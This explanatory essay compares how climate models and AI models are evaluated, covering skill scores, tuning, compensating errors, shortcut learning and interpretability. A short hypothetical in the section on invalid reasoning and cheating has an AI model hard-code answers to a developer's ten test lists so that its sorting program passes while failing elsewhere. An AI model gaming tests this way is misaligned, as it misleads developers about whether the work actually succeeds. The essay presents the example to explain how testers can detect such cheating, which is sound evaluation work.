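# Evaluating AI Systems by Their Internal Processes: What Climate Modelling Can and Cannot Teach

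## How climate models and AI models are evaluated

Model evaluation tests whether a computer model is good enough for its intended use. Climate models are often used to make projections, which estimate how temperature, rainfall or sea ice will change over the coming decades if greenhouse gases follow an assumed path. Climate scientists can't yet check a projection for 2100 against measurements, so they check how well a model reproduces the past climate and, increasingly, whether it gets particular physical processes right. People who test AI models have a related problem. They can score a model's answers now, but they also want to know how it will behave on inputs that no test covered. Some AI researchers propose mechanism-level evaluation, which judges a model by the internal computation that produces its answers as well as by the answers. The question is whether climate scientists' practice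 offers a workable template for this.

### What a climate model is

A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. Its builders divide the planet into thousands of three-dimensional grid cells and write equations for the material in each cell and the energy moving through it. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), scientists run the model by first specifying the forcing (outside influences on the climate, such as the amount of greenhouse gas in the air). A computer then solves the equations in every cell, passes the results to neighbouring cells and repeats the process for each step of simulated time.

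The cells are large, about 100 km across according to LMD's *How does a climate model work?*, an explainer from a French meteorology laboratory. Clouds are much smaller, so modellers cannot calculate them directly from the fluid equations. Instead, they use a parameterization, a simplified formula for a process too small to simulate. A rain parameterization, for example, starts from the water vapour in a cell and calculates how much condenses, what share of the condensed water falls as rain, and what share of the rain evaporates on the way down, all as averages over the cell.

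Different modelling groups write different parameterizations. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, lists these differences among the important reasons why models disagree. Parameterizations are a major source of error, but they also help modellers trace errors, because each is an identifiable piece of code that somebody wrote to represent something in the world.

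### Scoring a model against the past

The simplest check compares a model's output with observations and reduces the differences to one number, a skill score. A common choice is the root-mean-square error. For *n* pairs of modelled values *m* and observed values *o*, it is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - o_i)^2}$$

Suppose three weather stations recorded 10, 15 and 20°C, and a model gives 11, 13 and 22°C. The errors are +1, −2 and +2°C. Their squares are 1, 4 and 4, the mean is 3, and the square root of that is about 1.7°C. Squaring stops the warm errors from cancelling the cold ones (the plain average of the errors is only 0.3°C) and gives large errors extra weight.

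In practice, evaluators repeat this calculation for many places, seasons and variables. In *Systematic benchmarking of climate models*, Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) describe the usual display, a "portrait diagram" whose coloured squares or triangles show each model's error for each variable relative to the median error of all the models. If the median error in the example were 2.0°C, the toy model's error would be about 13 per cent below it. This shows how the model compares with the others, but not whether an error of 1.7°C is small enough for a particular purpose. Hassler and colleagues also warn that a model's rank depends on the chosen metric and very strongly on the chosen set of observations.

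### Why a good score on the past is not enough

In 2007, the IPCC asked whether a model's accuracy on past climate indicates how accurate its projections are. It noted that this cannot be tested directly, because no observed period had changes in forcing like those expected this century. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Notz (2015), in *How well must climate models agree with observations?*, examined the difficulty using Arctic sea ice. In one example, he compared two runs of a model from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology that had the same forcing but started from very slightly different conditions in 1850. Between 1979 and 2012, the September ice shrank in one run much as satellites recorded, but grew in the other. Both runs used the same equations, so a score that ranks one above the other measures chance. The climate is chaotic, and the real world shows us only one of the many histories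 that the same forcing allows. Averaging over 30 years does not remove the problem, at least for sea ice. When a newer version of the model was run 100 times, it produced a wider spread of 30-year trends than all the simulations from many models that Notz had used to estimate natural variability.

A good model can match observations poorly by chance, and tuning can make a poor model match them well. Modellers adjust uncertain parameters until the output matches chosen observations. Some groups tune to the average thickness of winter ice, so comparing their models' ice thickness with observations later reveals little about the models' physics. Processes also change as the climate warms. Ice that had survived several summers used to dominate the Arctic, but thinner first-year ice with different properties now covers much of it, so a formula fitted to the old ice may work badly for the new ice.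 AI researchers would call the new ice out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the conditions the model was trained or tuned on.

Some measures may be irrelevant to the projection. Few of the models Notz examined matched the size of the observed yearly swing in ice area, even after he allowed for natural variability. But he found no clear correlation between a model's yearly swing and how fast it loses ice, so a mismatch may not be a good reason to discard a model.

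Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, tested whether the models that perform best in one period also perform well in the next. They ranked 17 models by their error in global mean temperature over a 20-year period, averaged the best ones, and compared that average with observations from the next 20 years, repeating the exercise across the twentieth century. The selected groups did no better than the average of all 17. Of the eight best models in one period, 62 per cent on average dropped out of the top eight in the next. Chance alone would give about 53 per cent, because nine of the seventeen places lie outside the top eight, so a high rank in one period did not help predict a high rank in the next. With 10-year periods the figure was 46 per cent, slightly better than chance. Reifen and Toumi suspect that different feedbacks dominate in different decades, so different models do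 well. Their test covers only average surface temperature in one century, and they still regard good agreement with past climate as a reason for confidence.

RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, reported that past climate models had projected later warming well, and concluded that current models are probably "getting things right for mostly the right reasons". Projecting future warming is a harder test than matching past temperatures, because nobody can tune a model to temperatures that have not happened yet. But this test covers only the rate of surface warming, and RealClimate calls the most accurate of the early projections, from 1972, somewhat fortuitous. The record is a good reason to trust models on global warming, but much weaker evidence that they are right about sea ice or regional rainfall.

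### From comparing outputs to examining processes

Before the 1980s, modelling groups mostly analysed their own models. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, by Durack, Taylor and colleagues, describes how groups came to compare their models with one another. These comparisons examined processes from the start. A project that began in 1982 compared only the code that calculates radiation, and found disagreements of 30 to 70 watts per square metre for heat radiation under clear skies. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air alters the planet's energy balance by roughly 4 watts per square metre. Later in the decade, a project named FANGIO gave 19 atmospheric models the same change in sea surface temperature. Its participants concluded that the models differed in their sensitivity mainly because of cloud feedbacks, the ways in which clouds respond to warming and then amplify or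 dampen it.

The first large standard comparison was the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which began in 1989. Every model had to simulate the decade 1979–1988 under the same observed conditions (Gates, Boyle and colleagues, 1998, *An Overview of the Results of the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP)*). These included sea surface temperature, and a model with a prescribed ocean surface cannot simulate climate change. A working group of the World Climate Research Programme therefore set up the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) in 1995 for models that also simulate the ocean. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the US laboratory that hosted the output, investigators use it to try to discover why models respond differently to the same input or, more typically, just to identify where the models agree or share a fault.

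CMIP1 had 21 models and one experiment. The third round, which modelling centres endorsed in 2003, added simulations of the twentieth century that researchers could compare directly with observations. CMIP has since grown to more than 100 models, hundreds of experiments and over 15 petabytes of output. These changes made it much easier to score models, but not to explain their scores.

In 2019, *Taking climate model evaluation to the next level*, by Eyring, Cox and colleagues, pointed out that scientists can judge models only against past and present observations, and that the resulting criteria may have little bearing on projections. Finding an error also doesn't reveal its cause. For example, models tend to make the ocean too warm off the west coasts of continents. Some researchers attribute this to badly simulated clouds, others to the way the models bring cold water up from below. Its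 proposals included shared software for routine evaluation and wider use of emergent constraints, which are relations across many models between something observable now and something uncertain in the future.

*Process-Oriented Evaluation of Climate and Weather Forecasting Models*, by Maloney, Gettelman and colleagues, reported on a NOAA task force that built process-oriented diagnostics. Each diagnostic describes a specific physical process, or a behaviour emerging from several, that scientists think a model needs in order to reproduce an observed phenomenon. For example, tropical rains strengthen and weaken over a period of weeks. An evaluator could score only the size of that fluctuation, whereas a process-oriented diagnostic measures how strongly the model's storm clouds respond to the humidity of the air above the lowest layer. This response separates models with strong fluctuations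 from models with weak ones.

The task force was motivated by the fact that modellers who improved a model's simulation of the fluctuation had often made its simulation of the average climate worse, which suggested that they had improved the fluctuation for the wrong reasons. Maloney and colleagues also advise measuring as close to the process as possible. Different combinations of droplet number and liquid water can give a cloud the same effect on radiation, so an evaluator who looks only at radiation cannot tell which combination the model has produced.

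### Four terms for testing a climate model

Researchers have used the words for all this loosely. Hassler and colleagues propose four definitions, which they admit overlap:

- Verification means checking that the code correctly implements the processes its designers specified, for instance that the simulated atmosphere conserves energy and mass.
- Process validation means determining how well the model represents processes as they are in the real world, particularly for the model's intended use. It may or may not involve observations.
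- Evaluation means comparing a simulation with one or more sets of observations. It is possible only for the historical period, and only for things that somebody has measured.
- Benchmarking means judging finished simulations against a standard fixed beforehand (observations, other models or some other criterion), often with a verdict on how good they are.

A rain formula could pass verification but fail process validation if the code correctly computes a formula that does not describe real rain. Of process validation, evaluation and benchmarking, Hassler and colleagues list only process validation as usable on simulations of the future. That is a large part of its appeal to anyone interested in the climate of 2100, but being able to apply a check to a projection does not show that a projection that passes is right.

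### How AI researchers score models

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train these networks rather than writing the equivalent of a rain formula for each task. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve on the training examples.

AI researchers then score the trained model on benchmarks, which in AI are usually fixed sets of tasks with a way of marking them. A model that answers 170 of 200 questions correctly scores 85 per cent. Testers try to use held-out questions, which were not in the training data, because a model may otherwise reproduce memorised answers. When a task has no single right answer, they may report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's output to another's.

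Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, object that two models can behave identically on such tests while relying on very different internal mechanisms, one sound and the other brittle. They cite a well-known case from language research in which models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On popular datasets, models could often answer correctly when shown only one of the two sentences. Their scores were accurate counts of correct answers but did not measure the ability to compare sentences, which was the point of the test.

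### Activations and interpretability

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. With inputs of 3 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the total is 0.5, which is positive, so the unit's activation is also 0.5. The weights stay the same after training, while the activations change with the input. Anyone who can run the network on their own machine can record every activation, but interpreting them is difficult because the network's code doesn't specify what a value like 0.5 measures.

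Interpretability is the study of how this internal computation produces the output. Researchers try to find out which activations carry which information and which parts of the network cause which behaviour. An invented example from Lee and colleagues shows why this is hard. A model translating "the doctor" into Spanish has to pick a grammatical gender, and a researcher finds a unit that is active whenever the model picks the masculine. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The unit might therefore respond to doctors, which would mean the model has a bias, or to men, which would mean the model is following ordinary grammar. The researcher can tell which only by testing sentences that separate the two, such as one about a man who is not a doctor.

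Lee and colleagues think interpretability could become a form of evaluation in its own right if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new failures. They say many current methods do not meet that standard. Altering an internal feature often changes a model's behaviour on one input but not on a similar one.

### Three kinds of understanding

*Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025), written for climate scientists starting to use neural networks, offers a vocabulary that fits both fields. It distinguishes three kinds of understanding that a scientist can have of a model.

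Instrumental understanding is knowing how well a model performed on some test. Knowing the 1.7°C error above is an example, and so is knowing that a model scored 85 per cent on a benchmark.

Statistical understanding means being able to give a reason to trust a model by pointing to relations between its inputs and outputs. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a network that produces fine-scale temperature maps from coarse climate data. An analysis of which inputs mattered most found that the network relied mainly on air temperature at several heights to estimate temperatures near the ground in North America. This is physically plausible, which makes the results easier to believe, but it doesn't show how the network calculated the near-ground temperatures from those inputs.

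Component-level understanding means being able to identify which part of a model caused a success or failure. In 1995, Gleckler and colleagues investigated why atmospheric models implied that heat in the southern oceans flowed north, when it should flow towards the pole. When they replaced the models' cloud effects on radiation with observed values and recalculated, the implied flow reversed, which showed that the models' clouds were at fault. In 2018, Bau and colleagues did similar work on a neural network. They identified units in an image generator that produced particular objects, such as trees, and showed that turning those units up or down changed the trees in the picture.

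O'Loughlin and colleagues consider component-level understanding the firmest basis for trust. They concede that it comes in degrees even for climate models, whose parts interact so much that the whole does not behave as the sum of its parts. In the ocean example, Gleckler and colleagues replaced one set of output data with measurements of the same quantity, without needing to examine the cloud code. They could do this because satellites can observe how clouds affect radiation.

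### Outputs, relations and internals

Discussions of "process-based" or "mechanistic" evaluation often run together three activities that call for different evidence.

| What the tester examines | In a climate model | In an AI model | What the tester compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The error in simulated temperature | The share of benchmark questions answered correctly | Measurements, or an answer key |
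| Relations among outputs | Whether simulated storm clouds respond to humidity as real ones do | Whether the gender in a translation changes when only the profession changes | The same relation in nature, or a rule that people have chosen |
| Internals | Whether the radiation code gives correct values when run by itself | What a unit's activation represents, and what changes when a researcher alters it | For the radiation code, measurements or a more exact calculation; for the activation, nothing in nature |

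Most climate process diagnostics examine relations among a model's outputs, such as humidity and rainfall. Instruments also measure these quantities, so an evaluator can compare the simulated relation with the real one. Mechanism-level evaluation of AI examines a model's internals, and no instrument can measure what the activation of a unit in a language model ought to have been. AI researchers therefore need another standard of correctness, and how much they can borrow from climate science depends largely on whether they can find one.

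## Cases of right answers for the wrong reasons

Examining a model's processes is worthwhile only if good outputs sometimes come from bad processes, and researchers have found that they do in both climate modelling and AI. Climate scientists often find compensating errors, which are two or more faults whose effects cancel, so that the output looks right. In AI, models often rely on shortcuts, patterns in the data that lead to correct answers without the ability the test was supposed to measure. Researchers can't detect either problem from a good score alone. They usually find it by changing the model or its inputs, or by comparing some other quantity.

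### Two faults behind one good pressure map

*Diagnosing the Causes of Bias in Climate Models* (Palmer and Weisheimer, 2009) describes a UK Met Office climate model from around the 1980s whose grid points were several hundred kilometres apart. Compared with observations, the model's average surface pressure from December to February looked fairly realistic in the northern hemisphere but very poor in the southern hemisphere, where the pressure pattern implied that the westerly winds known as the roaring forties were much too weak. Since most of the southern hemisphere is ocean, an evaluator might reasonably have guessed that the model had too much friction between air and sea.

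A second set of simulations halved the grid spacing without changing the friction over the sea. These simulations now reproduced the southern hemisphere quite well, but the northern hemisphere got worse, with westerly winds that were too strong.

Friction with the surface constantly slows these winds, and weather systems make up the loss by carrying momentum towards the poles from lower latitudes. The weather systems can do this only if they tilt in a particular direction. A coarse grid represents the tilt badly, so the coarse model supplied too little momentum. In the north, the model also removed too little. Mountains slow the air, partly by setting off waves that travel upwards and break in the stratosphere, and the model had no formula for the drag from mountains too small for its grid. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the northern winds came out about right.

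Suppose, using invented numbers, that the wind settles at the speed where supply equals loss, and that the loss is the drag multiplied by the wind speed. If the true supply is 10 and the true drag is 1, the wind should be 10. The coarse model supplies only 6. Over the southern ocean, where its drag is correct, the wind is 6. In the north, the missing mountains cut the drag to 0.6, so the wind is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10, which is correct. A finer grid restores the supply to 10, which corrects the southern wind but raises the northern wind to 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 17.

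Anyone who scored only the northern hemisphere would have preferred the coarse model, although the finer one had fewer faults. The guess about the ocean would also have been wrong. The remaining problem was too little drag over land. Modellers later wrote a parameterization for the missing mountain waves.

Palmer and Weisheimer wanted to know how two such different processes could have similar effects. They used a system of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, which is chaotic, as the weather is. They treated the original equations as the real world and made a faulty "model" of it by adding a constant push of size *f* in direction *θ*:

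$$\dot X = -\sigma X + \sigma Y + f\cos\theta, \qquad \dot Y = -XZ + rX - Y + f\sin\theta, \qquad \dot Z = XY - bZ$$

The faulty version spent too much time at positive values of *X*, even though its error, with *f* = 10 and *θ* = 135°, pushes *X* downwards by about 7. A run with *θ* = 0, which pushes *X* upwards, looked statistically similar, so the obvious guess from the output would be wrong. The system tends to respond along its own main pattern of variation, even when the push points elsewhere. In the real atmosphere, the main patterns are a strengthening and weakening of the westerly winds around each pole. Unrelated faults can therefore all make these winds too strong or too weak, and their effects on the winds can cancel. This is why Palmer and Weisheimer recommend also checking a model's first few hours of forecast, before its errors have had time to spread.

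### Matching past warming in different ways

The best-known case in climate science concerns twentieth-century warming. How much a model warms depends on the forcing, in watts per square metre, and on how strongly the model responds to it. The usual measure of the response is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Greenhouse gases exert a positive forcing. Aerosols, small airborne particles, many of them from burning fuel, offset part of it by reflecting sunlight and making clouds brighter. Scientists know the greenhouse forcing much better than the aerosol forcing.

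Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found that total human forcing differed by a factor of two across a wide range of models. Much of the difference came from aerosol forcing, which varied threefold. Models with higher climate sensitivity tended to have smaller total forcing, so models with very different sensitivities could produce similar past warming.

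A simplified calculation shows why this matters for projections. It multiplies the forcing by a fixed response and ignores the time the ocean takes to warm:

| | Response (°C per W/m²) | Past forcing (W/m²) | Past warming (°C) | Future forcing (W/m²) | Future warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

If the real past warming was 1.0°C, both models match it exactly, yet their projections differ by 1.5°C. Aerosols allowed the two models to have different forcings in the past. Aerosols matter less in the future because greenhouse gases keep accumulating while clean-air rules limit aerosol emissions.

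Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, includes the ocean. His energy balance can be written as

$$F = Q + \frac{T}{S}$$

where *F* is the total forcing, *Q* is the heat flowing into the ocean (about 0.7 W/m²), *T* is the observed warming (0.7°C) and *S* is the eventual warming per watt per square metre. Take 4 W/m² as the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. A model with a sensitivity of 2°C then has *S* = 0.5 and needs a forcing of 0.7 + 1.4 = 2.1 W/m² to match the record. With a sensitivity of 4°C, *S* is 1 and the model needs 1.4 W/m². Doubling the sensitivity requires only a one-third cut in forcing, and estimates of the human forcing at the time ran from 0.6 to 2.4 W/m². The temperature record could not settle which model was right.

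In CMIP3, the generation of models after those Kiehl studied, Knutti found a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and total forcing. To measure its effect, he ran a simpler climate model many times with different sensitivities and aerosol forcings, then compared a set of runs in which the two were unrelated with a set that had the CMIP3 correlation. The correlation narrowed the spread in warming by about 20 per cent. A stronger correlation of −0.8 cut the spread by more than half in the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, but made little difference by 2100. So compensation can make the spread among models understate the uncertainty about past warming, without greatly distorting the range of their long-term projections.

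Knutti was more concerned about what the models left out. Only 7 of the 23 CMIP3 models included one of the two ways in which aerosols alter clouds, and only 5 included the other. When he reduced the forcing in his simpler model by 0.5 W/m² to represent such effects, it no longer matched past warming. To restore the match, he had to raise the average sensitivity by at least 2°C, to 5.2°C. He thought the CMIP3 models most likely matched the record despite these omissions because the real aerosol effect is fairly small. If it is large, their match was partly spurious.

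None of this undermines the finding that humans caused most of the recent warming. Knutti points out that scientists base that finding on the pattern of warming across space and time, and that they let the size of each simulated response vary when they fit the models to observations.

### Breaking the total into parts

A global average can hide faults that are visible in its components. Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, split the warming simulated by 11 CMIP3 models into three parts: the direct effect of the forcing, the effect of feedbacks, and the effect of heat storage and transport. They estimated each model's feedbacks from a separate experiment in which carbon dioxide rose by 1 per cent a year, and used these estimates to work out the twentieth-century forcing.

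For 10 of the 11 models, the observed global trend fell within the range expected from natural variability. But the more sensitive models did not always warm more. The exception, a Japanese model called MIROC3.2(medres), was among the more sensitive in the carbon dioxide experiment, yet it warmed the least over the twentieth century. An American model, CCSM3.0, had a low to middling sensitivity and warmed the most. The models had included different forcings, and some left out soot or changes in land use, for instance.

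Three other models had too much warming in the tropics and too little extra warming in the Arctic, which Crook and Forster traced to unrealistic patterns of forcing. Two more had too much extra warming in the Arctic because of their feedbacks. All five had global trends within the expected range. Since future warming depends much more on feedbacks than past warming did, Crook and Forster concluded that scientists could not narrow the projections by giving more weight to the models that best matched the twentieth century.

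The later CMIP6 models include more of the ways aerosols affect clouds, and researchers have found compensation in them too. *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* (Wang, Soden and colleagues, 2021) examined 30 models with sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6°C. The models whose clouds amplified greenhouse warming most also tended to have the strongest cooling from aerosols acting on clouds. The strength of one effect statistically accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in the other across all 30 models, 83 per cent among the 15 that best matched past warming, and 17 per cent among the other 15. One would expect this difference if modellers had adjusted or selected their models to match past warming.

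Wang and colleagues then looked for an observation that could separate the two kinds of model. Most human-made aerosols are in the northern hemisphere, so strong aerosol cooling should hold back warming there more than in the south. Between 1950 and 2000, the nine models with the strongest cloud feedback warmed too little in the north relative to the south, while the nine with the weakest were closer to the observations. The global average had barely distinguished the two groups because it combines the hemispheres.

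The correlation doesn't prove that anyone tuned the models to match the temperature record. Among 17 CMIP6 models for which researchers measured total aerosol forcing directly, that forcing had no significant relation to sensitivity. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because many of those models matched past warming less well. A physical link between aerosol forcing and sensitivity could also produce the correlation without any tuning. Wang and colleagues looked for such a link and found no evidence of one, but in later experiments with two models, making cloud water turn into rain faster both strengthened the effect of aerosols on clouds and changed how clouds responded to warming.

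### Tuning to a known answer

Modellers have to do some tuning, because an untuned climate model drifts from the observed climate. Tuning becomes a problem for evaluation when someone later presents the tuned quantity, such as the ice thickness mentioned earlier, as a test the model passed.

*Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) is an unusually open account of tuning a model to past warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner's group at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology had found programming errors in the atmospheric part of its model. The old version had a sensitivity of about 3.5°C and already warmed more than observed. Correcting the errors raised the sensitivity to about 7°C, because low clouds in the tropics disappeared too readily as the model warmed. As in the pressure example, removing real faults made an important result look worse.

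The group decided to aim for about 3°C. The standard way to measure sensitivity can take weeks or months, so they used a quicker method that Cess and colleagues had suggested. They ran the atmosphere for ten simulated years with normal sea temperatures and for ten with the sea 4°C warmer, and calculated *λ*, the change in the planet's energy balance per degree of warming. They then scaled the known sensitivity of the old version:

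$$\text{ECS} \approx \text{ECS}_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\lambda_{\text{old}}}{\lambda}$$

In the corrected model, *λ* was about half its old value, so the estimated sensitivity doubled from 3.5°C to 7°C. The two runs took one night, so the group could check the sensitivity after each change. The most effective change was to increase the rate at which shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air. The finished model had a sensitivity of about 2.8°C and matched the warming of the past century very well.

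This match is weak evidence that the model's clouds are right. Mauritsen and Roeckner chose the target sensitivity from their general experience rather than from a detailed estimate of the Earth's true value, and they did not constrain the individual feedbacks, which may differ from independent estimates.

A climate model's match with the historical record is weaker evidence that the model is sound if modellers tuned it to fit that record. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model is as likely to be sound as unsound. Without tuning, a sound model would match the record 80 per cent of the time and an unsound one 20 per cent, so a match raises the probability that the model is sound from 50 to 80 per cent. If modellers keep adjusting the model until its output fits, a sound model might match 95 per cent of the time and an unsound one 90 per cent, so a match raises the probability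 only to about 51 per cent. The same reasoning applies when an AI developer uses a benchmark to choose between versions of a model and then reports the chosen version's score on that benchmark.

A match achieved by tuning still carries some information, because tuning can fail. Mauritsen and Roeckner considered keeping a high climate sensitivity and offsetting it with strong aerosol cooling, but found that this would have made the second half of the twentieth century colder than observed. The timing of the observed warming therefore ruled out a combination that might have matched the total.

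Modelling groups differ in whether they tune their models to twentieth-century warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite a survey of 23 modelling centres in which 35 per cent called this warming an important target during development and 30 per cent said they would not consider it at all. RealClimate, citing the same survey, reports that about half the groups leave such trends out of their tuning so they can use them as a test.

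Isaac Held, a climate scientist at a NOAA laboratory, argues for using the record of past warming to tune models. Held (2016) discusses a conflict in which the settings that produced stronger aerosol cooling seemed easier to justify, and says he would still give past warming a lot of weight. He prefers to study models that offer a viable explanation of twentieth-century temperatures, even if they fit some other observations less well. Knutti also defends the practice, provided that people describe past warming as a constraint used in building the model and no longer as an independent check on it. This seems right. Tuning may well produce a better model, but evaluators then need other evidence to show that it did.

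One option is to test the suspected fault separately. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of climate model tests, requires a run driven only by aerosols, in which the model must simulate cooling, with an aerosol forcing between −2.0 and −0.5 W/m². That range is twice as wide as the difference in forcing between models A and B above, so the test can reject an extreme model but might well pass both A and B.

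### Shortcuts in language and images

A neural network can learn to give right answers for wrong reasons without anyone adjusting it by hand. Training reinforces any pattern that improves the outputs, even one unrelated to the task. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

The language test described earlier, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, became a standard example of right answers for the wrong reasons. As Lee and colleagues recount, Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues exposed its weakness in 2018 by removing one of the two sentences. If, for instance, the contradictory sentences contained "not" more often than the others, a model could score above chance by looking for that word in the remaining sentence.

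Removing a sentence can prove that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a model which sees both sentences relies on it. To find that out, a tester could keep the second sentence fixed, change the first so that the correct answer changes, and see whether the model's answer changes too. Researchers also wrote new tests that models could not solve with the known shortcuts. Lee and colleagues cite two on which models proved brittle, one by McCoy and colleagues (2019) that depended on sentence structure and one by Glockner and colleagues (2018) that depended on the meanings of words.

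Researchers then tried to repair the datasets and the models. Some used existing models to pick out harder examples or filter out those a shortcut could solve. Others changed the training so that models would avoid or unlearn the shortcut, which could work even when the training data still contained it. Such shortcuts therefore did not permanently limit what the models could do. But the repairs came after people had discovered the shortcuts, largely through trial, error and intuition.

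Medical imaging models can also be right for the wrong reasons, as an invented example shows. Hospital A treats the sickest patients, and 900 of its 1,000 chest X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 100 of 1,000 at Hospital B. The hospitals use different scanners, which leave slightly different marks on the images. A network that ignores the lungs and uses only these marks could label all of A's X-rays as pneumonia and none of B's, and it would be right for 1,800 of the 2,000, or 90 per cent. Testing it on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those images carry the same marks and it would again score about 90 per cent. But at a third hospital with A's type of scanner, where 10 per cent of X-rays show pneumonia, the network would label every X-ray as pneumonia and be right only 10 per cent of the time. An AI climate model that uses the steady rise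 of carbon dioxide as a stand-in for the date has the same weakness, because that link may not hold in a future unlike the past.

A shortcut like this has to be looked for differently from compensating errors. In the pressure example, two parts of the model were wrong and their effects cancelled. The X-ray network has only one fault, which stays hidden because every test image comes from a place where the shortcut works.

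### Invalid reasoning and cheating

When a model writes out its reasoning, testers can check the steps as well as the final answer. This is useful because a correct answer can follow from an invalid step. For example, someone asked to simplify 16/64 might cross out the two sixes and get 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. Crossing out the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9, when the correct answer is 1/3. Leaving out trivial cases such as 22/22, there are 720 fractions made of two-digit numbers without zeros in which the second digit of the top number is the same as the first digit of the bottom one. The method works for exactly four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A test that used only those four fractions and checked only the final answers would not reveal that the method is invalid.

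A marker can catch this by reading the working or by asking about other fractions. Reading the working is more limited when the solver is an AI model, because the written steps are themselves an output. An invalid step makes the written argument invalid, but even if every step is valid, the network's internal computation may not have followed them.

Cheating on a test exploits a weakness in the marking, whereas the weakness in the X-ray example is in the choice of images. Suppose a developer asks a model to write a program that sorts lists, and marks the program with ten test lists. The model could write a program that recognises those ten lists and returns stored answers. This program would pass all ten tests and fail on almost any other list. The developer can find the problem by running the program on a list the model has not seen, or by reading the code.

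Testers could expose the flaw in each of these AI examples from inputs and outputs alone. The examples are therefore a strong argument against relying on a single score, but a weaker one for examining a network's internals. Lee and colleagues offer the best reply. A tester who removes a sentence or tries a third hospital has already guessed what the shortcut might be. They hope that interpretability methods, if they become reliable enough, could find shortcuts that nobody has thought of, measure how much a model uses them and help to remove them.

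### From single cases to rates

A well-documented case proves that a failure is possible and often shows how it works. We cannot infer from it how common the failure is, because people write up the cases they notice, and faults that cancel look like success until someone changes one of them. Palmer and Weisheimer's example concerns one old model, so it is not evidence of how many good pressure maps from other models depend on cancelling faults.

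The studies of past warming go further because they examined whole groups of models, but a correlation across 30 models doesn't identify which are right for the wrong reasons. The 30 models are also not independent. In the study by Wang and colleagues, four of the nine models with the strongest cloud feedback came from a single centre, although the main results held with only one model per centre. To estimate how often correct outputs are right for the wrong reasons, researchers would have to choose a sample of them before knowing how the model produced them, and then check the process behind each one, including those nobody had reason to doubt.

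## Process diagnostics and component tests in climate models

Climate scientists have two main ways to check whether a model produces an output through the right process. They can calculate relations among the model's outputs and compare them with the same relations in nature, or they can change part of the model and see how its behaviour changes. Most process-oriented diagnostics use only the comparison. Changing the model is better for locating faults, but it usually requires access to the code, and the results describe the model, which may work differently from the climate.

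### Building a diagnostic for tropical rain

To build a process-oriented diagnostic, researchers start with a phenomenon that models simulate badly. A common choice is the Madden–Julian oscillation, a cluster of tropical storms thousands of kilometres across that usually forms over the Indian Ocean and moves east at about 5 metres per second. A new one arrives every 30 to 60 days. In one international comparison, only about a quarter of the models simulated the eastward movement well.

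Modellers then form a hypothesis about the process behind the phenomenon. Rising storm clouds draw in surrounding air. If that air is dry, cloud water evaporates into it, which cools the cloud and stops it from rising. Real storms should therefore grow tall mainly where the air above the lowest layer is moist. A model in which dry air does not weaken storms will produce rain too readily, which may stop moisture from building up into the large patches that the oscillation seems to depend on.

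The evaluators then choose measurable quantities that reflect this hypothesis. For example, they can compare the humidity a few kilometres up on days with light and heavy rain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real humidity rises from 55 per cent on light-rain days to 80 per cent on heavy-rain days, but a model's rises only from 65 to 72 per cent. The model's storms would then need much less extra moisture than real ones. Among CMIP3 and CMIP5 models, those with a larger rise tended to simulate the oscillation better.

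Maloney and colleagues describe another measure, the moisture adjustment time:

$$\tau = \frac{W'}{P'}$$

Here *W′* is the extra water vapour in a column of air during the oscillation, in millimetres, and *P′* is the extra rain, in millimetres per day. If 6 mm of extra vapour goes with 12 mm of extra rain a day, *τ* is half a day. With 4 mm of extra rain a day, *τ* is a day and a half. Across one group of models, those that rained out their extra moisture faster tended to have stronger oscillations. The correlation between *τ* and the strength of the oscillation was −0.72, so *τ* statistically accounted for about half of the differences in strength.

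The eastward movement seems to depend on where the moisture is. The oscillation's winds move moisture, making the air wetter east of the storms and drier to the west. Across about 25 simulations, models that more accurately reproduced the average moisture pattern around Indonesia and its neighbours also had more realistic eastward movement, with a correlation of about 0.8.

In observations, tropical rainfall increases sharply once the water vapour in a column of air passes a threshold that depends on the temperature. Maloney and colleagues show that a model from GFDL, a NOAA laboratory, reproduces this behaviour fairly well, while other models can differ considerably.

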